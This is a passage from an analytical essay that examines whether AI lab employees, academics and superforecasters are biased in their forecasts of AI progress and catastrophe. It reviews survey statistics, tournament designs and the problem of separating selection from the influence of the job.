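But the comparisons are far from independent. Many of the 68 forecasts share a question with others and differ only in date or percentile, and someone who expects many self-driving taxis in 2027 will probably expect many in 2030 too. Each group also appears in three of the six pairs. Significant differences therefore tend to clump. If they came in clumps of five, for example, the standard deviation would rise to about 10, and 32 would be only 1.2 standard deviations above the expected number. In that case, Murphy and colleagues' conclusion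 is reasonable, though their result doesn't show that the groups agree.

It shows even less about lab employees. Only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. With 76 people on each side, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about

2.8 × √(1/76 + 1/76) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations.

Suppose working at one of those five companies raised a person's forecasts by 0.7 standard deviations, nearly as much as the average effect in laboratory experiments on bias. If the other 56 people in the group were unaffected, the industry average would rise by only 0.7 × 20/76, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The comparison with computer scientists would detect a rise that small about one time in five. The actual chance was even lower because not everyone answered every survey.

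Looking at many forecasts together helps a little. If that shift applied to all 68, we would expect about 54 significant differences instead of 20. There were 32. If we again assume clumps of five, that result is about twice as probable without the shift as with it, which should only slightly reduce the suspicion that lab employees are different.

Without recruiting anyone else, the institute could run a much stronger test by comparing the 20 employees of the five companies directly with the 76 computer scientists. This test would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.7, but it would probably still miss a gap as small as the debaters'.

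*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) has the same weakness. It surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers, and most of its results combine the last two groups as "AI experts". Differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. All groups expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2030. But if AI progressed rapidly, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 3.5% for the median economist. Company employees with shares have a motive to believe the higher number, but nearly half of the AI experts did not work for AI companies, and economists may know more about what limits growth.

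### Why chief executives cannot stand in for their staff

Murphy and colleagues also compared the panel's forecasts with public predictions by AI company leaders, and that gap is very large. The table adds a forecast from a later survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Subject | Experts on the panel | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
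| AI progress by 2030 | 23% for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures | Elon Musk: about 100% that AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental work | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Sam Altman: probably before January 2029; Demis Hassabis: maybe 2030 to 2035 |
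| Jobs | White-collar employment grows 2% by the end of 2030 | Dario Amodei: overall unemployment could reach 10–20% by 2030 |

The questions do not match exactly. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost, while Altman gave no such definition. The 2050 date also applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying 80% by 50% suggests that a typical expert gave AGI by 2050 only about a 40% chance. The 23% partly reflects predictions of other people's opinions, because the question asked how panelists would describe the world in 2030. After readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* criticized how it presented that result, the institute revised the wording.

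Even if the questions matched perfectly, the gap would not show that lab employees are biased. Chief executives speak publicly to investors, recruits and legislators, while panelists can win prizes for accuracy, so much of the difference could come from executives tailoring what they say to their audience. Chief executives also have far larger stakes than their employees and spend much of their time arguing for one view, and such arguing seems to cause bias by itself. Murphy and colleagues also chose these quotations as examples of aggressive predictions. They summarize the leaders as expecting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, although Hassabis's range of five to ten years from August 2025 falls outside that period.

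The panel's data also suggest that employees do not all share their leaders' boldest views. If all 20 employees of the five companies had forecast faster progress than every computer scientist on the panel, the rank-based test that Murphy and colleagues used would detect a difference between industry and computer science about 85% of the time. That would give about 58 significant results among the 68 comparisons for that pair alone, but they found only 32 across all six pairs. These results rule out an effect this extreme, though the panel is too small to rule out a moderate effect of working at a lab.

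### Are unaffiliated experts just as worried?

In October 2026, Alexander defended the labs against the charge that their warnings are marketing. He argued that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are "just as concerned" as those with ties. If lab employees exaggerated the danger to raise the value of their shares, they should sound more worried than people without shares.

The surveys support half of this argument. Many researchers who don't work for the labs do take catastrophe seriously, and did so before the labs had much to sell. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median researcher already gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. OpenAI was about a year old then and Anthropic did not exist, so the labs' marketing can't have created that concern, though it may have added to it since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic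 risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which over half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

To show that the two groups are "just as concerned," Alexander needs a figure for lab employees too, and he does not give one. The 2024 survey he cites is mostly of academics. The 2023 survey and the London team's survey both found similar answers in industry and academia, but neither separated lab employees from the rest of industry. The interviews did, and the people with little concern about automated AI research were mostly academics. This is weak evidence against Alexander's claim because there were so few interviews.

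The best-known collective statement by lab employees can't fill this gap. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately if necessary. So many signatures make it hard to argue that only a few executives worry. But Anthropic alone reportedly has about 5,300 employees, so most lab employees did not sign, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed. Someone who thought catastrophe very unlikely might also have signed, because they could still want a way to slow development.

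Alexander's individual examples vary in how well they fit:

- **Geoffrey Hinton** was still at Google while his worry was growing, so he is better evidence that a person can leave a lab in order to warn than that outsiders worry.
- **Yoshua Bengio** fits much better, since he has spent his career mainly in universities. But he now also leads a nonprofit that works on safer AI, which gives him a stake in people taking the danger seriously.
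- **Yann LeCun** is an exception to the idea that company leaders exaggerate danger, but he also has a motive to play it down.
- **Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon** all used to work at labs. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and was still warning in September 2026, when he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported.

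Alexander chose the former employees because they had issued warnings, and people who leave a lab without worries rarely make the news. If 50 former employees have warned the public, they would be half of those who left if 100 had left, but only 1% if 5,000 had. A fair comparison would ask everyone who left the labs in a given year for an estimate.

Even if lab employees and outsiders gave identical risk estimates, the employees could still be biased. Suppose lab employees have seen evidence that would lead a person without shares to put the risk at 20%, but their shares lead them to say 10%. If outsiders also say 10% because they haven't seen that evidence, the estimates match only because the employees' bias offsets their better information. Alexander's argument is strong against the claim that people worry about AI only because they profit from worry, but it can't show that profit has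 no effect on lab employees' judgment.

### Who answers and who pays

All these comparisons depend on who chose to answer. In the AI Impacts survey, 85% of the people invited didn't respond. If half of the respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

AI Impacts has good reasons to think that the true range is much narrower. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many respondents could have been safety researchers. People who did their first degree in Asia responded less often than average and gave higher risk estimates,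 so their lower response rate probably reduced the overall estimate.

AI Impacts' best reply is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%, and enthusiasm for AI safety can hardly have drawn them to the survey. But this reply strengthens another criticism, that someone who has barely thought about extinction may answer 5% because it sounds small but not dismissive. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of other unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X". It replies that, to its knowledge, nobody has repeated that result, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

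The press coverage also drew criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the many headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. AI Impacts partly agrees, because its question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment and some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, a defender of the survey argued that missing responses matter less for comparisons between answers to different questions. This is true if the same people are missing each time. The argument doesn't apply to comparisons between employers, because lab employees may decline to respond for different reasons than academics, such as confidentiality rules or lack of time.

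Employees of leading labs made up 18% of the people invited to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel but only 8% of those who answered, so they were about 40% as likely to respond as everyone else. People with ties to the effective altruism movement were more than twice as likely to respond as others. If the lab employees who answered came disproportionately from that movement, they may have been more worried than their colleagues. Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight, and the overall results barely changed. But even if lab employees' forecasts were 0.7 standard deviations higher than everyone else's, doubling their weight from 8% to 16% would move the panel's average by only about 0.06 standard deviations. Reweighting also can't correct for differences between the lab employees who answered and those who did not.

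Critics also ask whether funders influence the results. AI Impacts says it has little incentive to please its funders, because money for such surveys has been easy to find. It adds that much of the money goes to paying respondents about $50 each to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on this and then introduce bias on purpose. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of dishonesty, but researchers who sincerely share their funders' concerns could still favor questions that make those concerns look important.

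Coefficient Giving, a safety funder supported by the early Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz, helped pay for both the panel and the survey about the economy. Murphy and colleagues reported that most experts expect much slower progress than the labs' leaders do. This is some evidence that the funder did not steer the results, since the finding would not help a funder that wanted people to fear imminent superintelligence. But the panel's first three surveys asked nothing directly about extinction, so their results could not have embarrassed a funder that takes that danger seriously.

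Surveys that play down the danger deserve the same suspicion. The London team works at a center for responsible innovation, a field that gains attention and grants when people worry about how companies use AI today. The team's open question favored familiar, present-day harms, just as AI Impacts' questions raised extinction with people who might never have mentioned it. The two teams could settle much of their dispute by running a joint survey. They would ask respondents what worries them most, then ask for a probability of catastrophe. They would also record whether each person works at a leading lab, elsewhere in industry or at a university.

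## Comparing domain experts with superforecasters

Lab employees and academics in AI both build careers on the subject, so comparing them can't show how someone without such a career would judge the evidence. Superforecasters are closer to that position, because most have no job, shares or grants that depend on which view of AI prevails.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues describe how early forecasting tournaments picked out the top performers each year and put them in elite teams. These forecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. That suggests skill, because if they had merely been lucky, their scores should have slipped back toward the average in the second year. But most of the evidence for such skill comes from geopolitical questions that took two years or less to settle, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues acknowledge in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*,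 and nobody knows how well the skill carries over to questions about the year 2100.

### The stakes superforecasters do have

Wanting a reputation for accuracy gives forecasters a reason to put the probability of extinction low. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so if humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who said 3% gets a penalty of 0.0009 and one who said 0.38% gets a penalty of about 0.00001. If humanity dies out, the second forecaster did worse, but nobody is left to calculate the scores, so someone who cared only about looking accurate should say zero.

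Superforecasters also have a method to defend. They often start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust it for the case at hand. If AI is about to change the world in an unprecedented way, base rates become a poor guide and their forecasting skill loses much of its value. An AI safety researcher's expertise would similarly lose value if the danger turned out to be imaginary. The superforecaster probably has less money at stake, but the debaters showed that people can be biased without a financial stake.

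Both of these stakes should push superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk down, while safety researchers' grants should push their estimates up. A gap between the two groups could therefore come from bias in either one.

Good forecasters do not all give low estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, puts the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter added that ties to particular communities make the comparison harder to interpret.

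### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The institute reports 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute reverses the last two numbers. The experts covered AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change, with more experts in AI than in any other field.

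Three of the people behind the project had already warned that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, pointed out that forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right, and that it is hard to find early signs of outcomes so far away. The new tournament therefore added discussion and several unusual rewards. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, give an account of it from Ezra Karger, one of its leaders. It had four stages:

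1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams and made final changes.

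Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The institute also set money aside to pay for accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

Such bonuses could not work for the year 2100, so the organizers asked participants for three answers to each long-term question: their own probability, which earned nothing, and predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say, which could earn rewards. Karger and his colleagues had tested this kind of reward on 1,500 members of the public, using questions with known answers. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people paid for neither. But the tournament's headline estimates of extinction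 come from the unpaid answers, so superforecasters, who have a record of being rewarded for accuracy, were not rewarded for it on the question most relevant here.

The table shows the median answers that Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
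| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural events, such as an asteroid, cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.004% | Almost identical |
| World economy grows over 15% in one year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |

The two groups agreed about asteroids, where millions of years of data supply a base rate. They also broadly agreed that AI would advance a long way this century. They disagreed much more about the consequences of that progress, such as explosive economic growth or extinction.

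Four months of argument narrowed the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI but did not close it. The experts' median started at 6% and the superforecasters' at 0.5%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, which left the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters'. Even this convergence may be a result of people dropping out. According to comments on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters did so, and if the more worried experts left early, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thought that the people who left would probably not have moved much, but he still called the dropouts a big problem for measuring changes in belief.

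The design may also have made people more stubborn. It first grouped experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, then mixed them and offered prizes for useful arguments. In the experiments on mock lawsuits and debating, taking a side was enough to bias people's judgment. One participant in this study wondered afterward whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Others blamed slow written exchanges, in which a reply could take more than a week.

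### Two months of structured argument

Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk and had too little time to absorb them. In April and May 2023, the institute tested this with a second project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

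Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were safety researchers and other people knowledgeable about AI, whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Coefficient Giving, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants and background reading for the skeptics.

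The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left most people alive and prosperous would not count. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

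The concerned group's move looks larger because it is measured in percentage points. In terms of odds, the group's estimate fell by a quarter, while the skeptics' rose by a fifth. Little of the concerned group's movement came from the debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public responded after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited a point about the evidence, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

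The useful evidence from these participants is what happened when they tried to resolve their disagreement. The organizers chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between them does not show how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are.

### Searching for evidence that would settle it

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Most would be settled by 2030. For the most promising ones, everyone estimated how likely each answer was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe given that answer.

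One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

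The skeptics' estimates help explain why. Karger said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. But they thought the finding was only about 1% likely, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. If no such finding appeared by 2030, their estimate would fall only from 0.10% to about 0.09%.

These answers could still provide the kind of test that Lilley and Wheaton's study suggests, because both groups said in advance how they would respond. When the METR question is settled, the institute could ask the same 22 people for new estimates. Skeptics who explained away a positive finding, or concerned participants who explained away a negative one, would show signs of motivated reasoning.

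Another informative crux for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence. But people may also follow their peers to keep their standing. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask participants how they would respond if an equally well-informed member of the other group changed position. Someone who wants only the information should take that nearly as seriously as a change by a peer.

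The two groups were much closer on the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The groups differed most about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

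Those dates also suit each group's interests. A danger four centuries away would attract few grants today, while slow change favors people whose method depends on the past. But the dates fit the assumptions that Rosenberg and colleagues found behind the disagreement, too. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that less intelligent species have often been wiped out when a more intelligent one arrived.

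The skeptics were also more worried than their numbers suggest. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Four explanations for the gap

Motive, recruitment, knowledge and starting assumptions could each produce a gap between worried experts and calm superforecasters. They differ in what else they predict.

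| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| The experts' stakes inflate their estimates | Experts with the most to gain give the highest estimates, mainly for their own field and where no outcome will soon prove them wrong |
| The tournament recruited experts who were already worried | Experts recruited in other ways give lower estimates |
| Superforecasters lack technical knowledge | Their estimates rise as they learn more |
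| The groups start from different assumptions | They can understand each other fully and still disagree, about other dangers as well as AI |

The tournament's leaders offer some support for motivated reasoning as an explanation. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the results, argues that the participants' failure to converge would be puzzling if they were careful Bayesians, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. The paper reports that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were.

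This pattern is consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with sincere belief in a distant danger. Someone who thinks AI will become deadly only once it far surpasses humans has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024, and someone with mostly worried friends could overestimate how worried other people are. The same test applies equally to the skeptics. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found little difference between their short-term forecasts, so the least worried were also unusual only on questions that would not be settled soon.

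The size of the gap suggests that motive is not the only cause. In odds, the experts' 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Earlier experiments suggested that opposing stakes might multiply odds by 1.5 to 4, so even at the top of that range, something else must account for another factor of two. The gap was similar for nuclear war, where the experts' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters'. Nuclear specialists have no stake in AI, though their own field also gains attention when people are afraid. Nobody recorded what individual experts stood to gain, so the most direct prediction of the motive explanation, that experts with more to gain from alarm give higher estimates, remains untested.

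The organizers contacted laboratories, companies and think tanks, and also recruited through their professional networks. Karger calls the participants a convenience sample, and many had ties to effective altruism. But the AI experts' initial estimate of 6% was close to the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which recruited far more broadly. The two questions were not identical, but the similar answers suggest that the recruitment method did not cause the experts' worry.

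Recruitment may even have narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they preferred working on the dangers to forecasting them. The institute already has the data for a better check, which would compare superforecasters with only those AI experts who had never attended an effective altruism meetup.

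The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did, although the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe are harder to attribute to ignorance of AI, because 80 hours of reading, calls and expert briefings raised those estimates by only 0.02 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the arguments is an unlikely explanation, at least for the skeptics in the second project. It's still possible that people need years of working with AI models to judge those arguments properly.

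The explanation that the two groups start from different assumptions fits the most evidence. It predicts that they will agree about asteroids, where the data leave little room for assumptions, and that long discussions will produce understanding without agreement. It also predicts that the disagreement will extend beyond AI. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. This result also fits the theory that worried experts suffer from a general foreboding. But Karger points out that people could have good reasons for linking these dangers, for example if they expect AI to help someone make a biological weapon.

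However, a starting assumption can also come from a motive. Superforecasters may assume that the world changes slowly because history supports it, or because it makes their hard-won skill more valuable. Similarly, safety researchers may trust long theoretical arguments because the arguments are sound or because their careers depend on them. The 2023 project's design could not separate these explanations. Participants had to summarize their opponents' case, whereas the exercise that worked in the mock lawsuit had people list the weaknesses in their own. If a future project used that exercise and the groups then held their assumptions less firmly, motive would become a stronger explanation.

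Some of the gap may also come from how people use small numbers. Members of the public gave far lower estimates after seeing the probabilities of other rare events, but Karger found that several had simply picked the lowest number offered, so the lower estimates are not obviously better. As of 2024, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. If experts are less used to tiny probabilities, the format may have raised their estimates more than superforecasters'.

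### How both groups moved in 2025 and 2026

Domain experts and superforecasters did not converge in 2022 and 2023, which made each group look unwilling to change its views. More recent forecasts of AI's impact have shifted more, especially those of superforecasters.

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how much AI would affect society by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute repeated the question in the panel's eighth survey, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It reported that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between them roughly halved in nine months because the superforecasters'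 average rose about twice as much.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that superforecasters keep expecting slow change to protect their methods. It seems more consistent with the experts having been better informed and outsiders catching up as the evidence became public. However, 74% of all participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. One point is a big difference on this scale, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds considerably.

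On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. The median member of each group thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. Part of this reversal must come from changes in the question and the people, because many of the panel's experts are not AI specialists. But superforecasters determined to play down AI would be unlikely to give earlier dates than the experts.

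None of these figures is an estimate of risk. A technology can be as important as agriculture and still do mostly good. Of the panel's superforecasters, 70% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. In the 2023 project, the two groups gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. Superforecasters could therefore have changed their minds about how fast AI will progress without becoming more worried about extinction.

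Their earlier answers suggest that they should now be somewhat less calm. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters said that they would more than quadruple their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 if AGI or something similarly transformative were to arrive by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave AGI by that date a 13% chance. The panel's superforecasters now give it at least 40%, since 80% × 50% is already 40% by 2047. If quadrupling takes 0.38% to about 1.5%, the estimate without AGI by 2070 must be about 0.2% for the overall figure to come out at 0.38%. The new overall estimate should then be

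0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 0.2% ≈ 0.7%.

This is only a rough guide, because it combines medians from different people who answered questions with different definitions of AGI. But the institute could ask the original superforecasters both questions again. If they now expect AGI much sooner and still say 0.38%, they should be able to name something that has made AI safer since 2022. If they can't, that would be some evidence of motivated reasoning, as it would be for experts who kept their estimates high after the dangers they predicted failed to appear.

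## Telling selection from the influence of the job

The gaps described so far, between lab employees and academics or between experts and superforecasters, can't show that anyone's work changed their mind, because people with different views also choose different work.

Suppose 100 engineers are qualified to work at an AI lab. Half of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and the other half at 25%. The lab hires 30 of the calmer engineers but only 10 of the worried ones, perhaps because few of the worried ones apply. The average estimate is then 10% among the lab's new employees and about 18% among the 60 engineers it didn't hire, although nobody has changed their mind. If half of the worried employees later quit, the lab's average falls to about 8%. An annual staff survey would seem to show employees growing calmer, even though each still held the view they arrived with.

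Selection could also make a lab's staff more worried than people outside it. A company with a reputation for caution, such as Anthropic, may attract people who fear AI and hope to make it safer.

### Who applies, who gets hired and who leaves

A 2025 essay, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, explains how this kind of sorting could fill a company with honest people who are all wrong in the same direction. It imagines a company that must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose a fifth of its market share for certain. People's guesses about the danger vary widely, so if the company hires only those whose guess is low enough to make the gamble look acceptable, its whole staff will sincerely support taking it. Nobody has to plan this, since an interviewer who thinks they are judging "culture fit" could produce the same result.

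The essay adds mechanisms that work after hiring. Employees may stay silent because they expect the company to replace anyone who objects with someone who complies. A company may divide information among teams that rarely talk, so nobody sees the whole danger. These are arguments about what could happen, and the essay calls its list an "existence proof" rather than an accurate picture of real AI companies.

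In the discussion below the essay, an OpenAI employee called selective hiring "very real", saying that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. The employee thought that compartmentalized information mattered much less, and that the company hardly ever fired people for worrying about extinction. The employee also guessed that the vast majority of colleagues did not take the danger seriously. These are one insider's impressions, but the employee also noted that OpenAI's staff had roughly doubled every year. At that rate, at least half of the employees at any time have been there for less than a year, so their average view depends heavily on whom the company has just hired.

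Departures are easier to count than the views of applicants. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Kokotajlo had quit after losing trust in the company. If his estimate is roughly right, and these were some of OpenAI's most worried employees, their departure would have lowered the average level of worry among its staff. Some of them may have raised the average at another lab, since Jan Leike, who had co-led one of OpenAI's safety teams, moved to Anthropic.

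To measure selection directly, a lab could ask applicants for a risk estimate that the interviewers never see. Researchers could then compare the estimates of everyone who applied, those who received an offer, those who accepted and those who were still there two years later. One participant in the discussion proposed also counting how many of the employees who have openly disagreed with the company's direction still work there after two years. Another warned that someone who finds no sign of filtering can always claim that it happens less directly. Investigators should therefore list in advance the kinds of filtering they plan to check for.

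### Following the same people into and out of a lab

To separate influence from selection, researchers have to ask people for the same estimate at several points in their careers and, on the same dates, ask similar people who didn't change jobs. The best comparison group would be finalists whom an AI lab liked but had no room for. People who turned down an offer would be less suitable, because worry about AI may be why they declined.

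| When to ask | What has changed since the previous answer |
|---|---|
| Twice before joining | Nothing connected with the job |
| A few months after joining | Salary, colleagues, promised equity and access to inside information |
| Just after equity vests | The person can now quit without losing that equity |
| A year after leaving | The salary and the colleagues are gone, but the person may still own shares |

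Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who join a lab have a median estimate of 15% before they join and 10% a year later. Over the same year, the median in the comparison group falls from 15% to 14%. The estimated influence of the job is

(10 − 15) − (14 − 15) = −4 percentage points.

The comparison group's one-point fall reflects what both groups could see, such as encouraging news about AI safety. Different starting views can't explain the remaining four points of the joiners' fall, because both groups began at 15%. The job has lowered the joiners' estimate by about a third when expressed as odds, which is close to the smaller effect that the experiments on debaters suggested.

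This calculation assumes that the joiners' estimates would also have fallen by one point if they had stayed in their old jobs. That could be false, because people may take a lab job when they are already becoming less worried. Asking everyone twice before the move would reveal such a trend. The researchers also have to keep questioning joiners who quit. If the most worried joiners leave and stop answering, the group's median will fall even if no individual's estimate does.

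Unequal access to information is harder to deal with. Suppose the lab's unpublished safety tests are reassuring and would lead someone with no stake to say 11% instead of 14%. Then information accounts for three of the four points and the job's influence for one. If the tests are instead alarming and would lead the same person to say 20%, the job has lowered the joiners' estimate by ten points, from 20% to 10%, but the calculation still gives four.

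Researchers could add a third group that sees the same tests but owns no equity, such as outside evaluators under contract, although these evaluators depend on the lab's goodwill for their access. They could also question employees just before and just after their equity vests, when their access should stay the same. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's staff must work there for six months before their stock vests, so researchers could question them in the fifth and seventh months. This would mainly test whether the fear of losing equity had affected their answers, because employees start hoping for a high share price before then.

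Existing studies of lab employees don't provide these measurements. Field and colleagues interviewed each of their 25 researchers once, so the divide they found between labs and academia could come from selection, influence or both. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more promising because it questions the same experts repeatedly. If it regularly asked about catastrophe, it would have forecasts from before and after the move for any member who joined or left a lab. Few will move in any one year, so the institute would need to wait longer or recruit a larger panel.

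### What lab leaders said before they had labs

For a few famous people, earlier public statements can replace the missing first survey. Alexander uses such statements to argue that the warnings from heads of AI companies are not marketing, since these people were "giving the exact same warnings before they had AI companies".

Dario Amodei's record goes back the furthest. In October 2013, while doing postdoctoral research in biophysics at Stanford, he joined a discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements and an edited, partly paraphrased transcript. Amodei considered dangerous AI worth debating, and he agreed that a very intelligent machine could in principle pursue a worthless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

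But in MIRI's transcript, Amodei also doubted several of the institute's reasons for expecting disaster. He questioned whether an AI built from opaque learned components would necessarily be dangerous. He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might fail early because they misunderstood it, and thought that designers could probably find ways to make an AI much less likely to manipulate people. He did not warn anywhere in the transcript that a catastrophe was likely. "The exact same warnings" therefore overstates what he said in 2013.

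It fits 2017 better. Alexander quotes a podcast from that year, when Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. In it, Amodei feared that companies would neglect safety in an arms race and hoped that they could cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, so Amodei had no shares in it to protect. However, his worry seems to have grown between 2013 and 2017, the same years in which he entered the AI industry. Rapid progress in AI could easily explain the change, but the early record cannot rule out some influence from his new job and colleagues.

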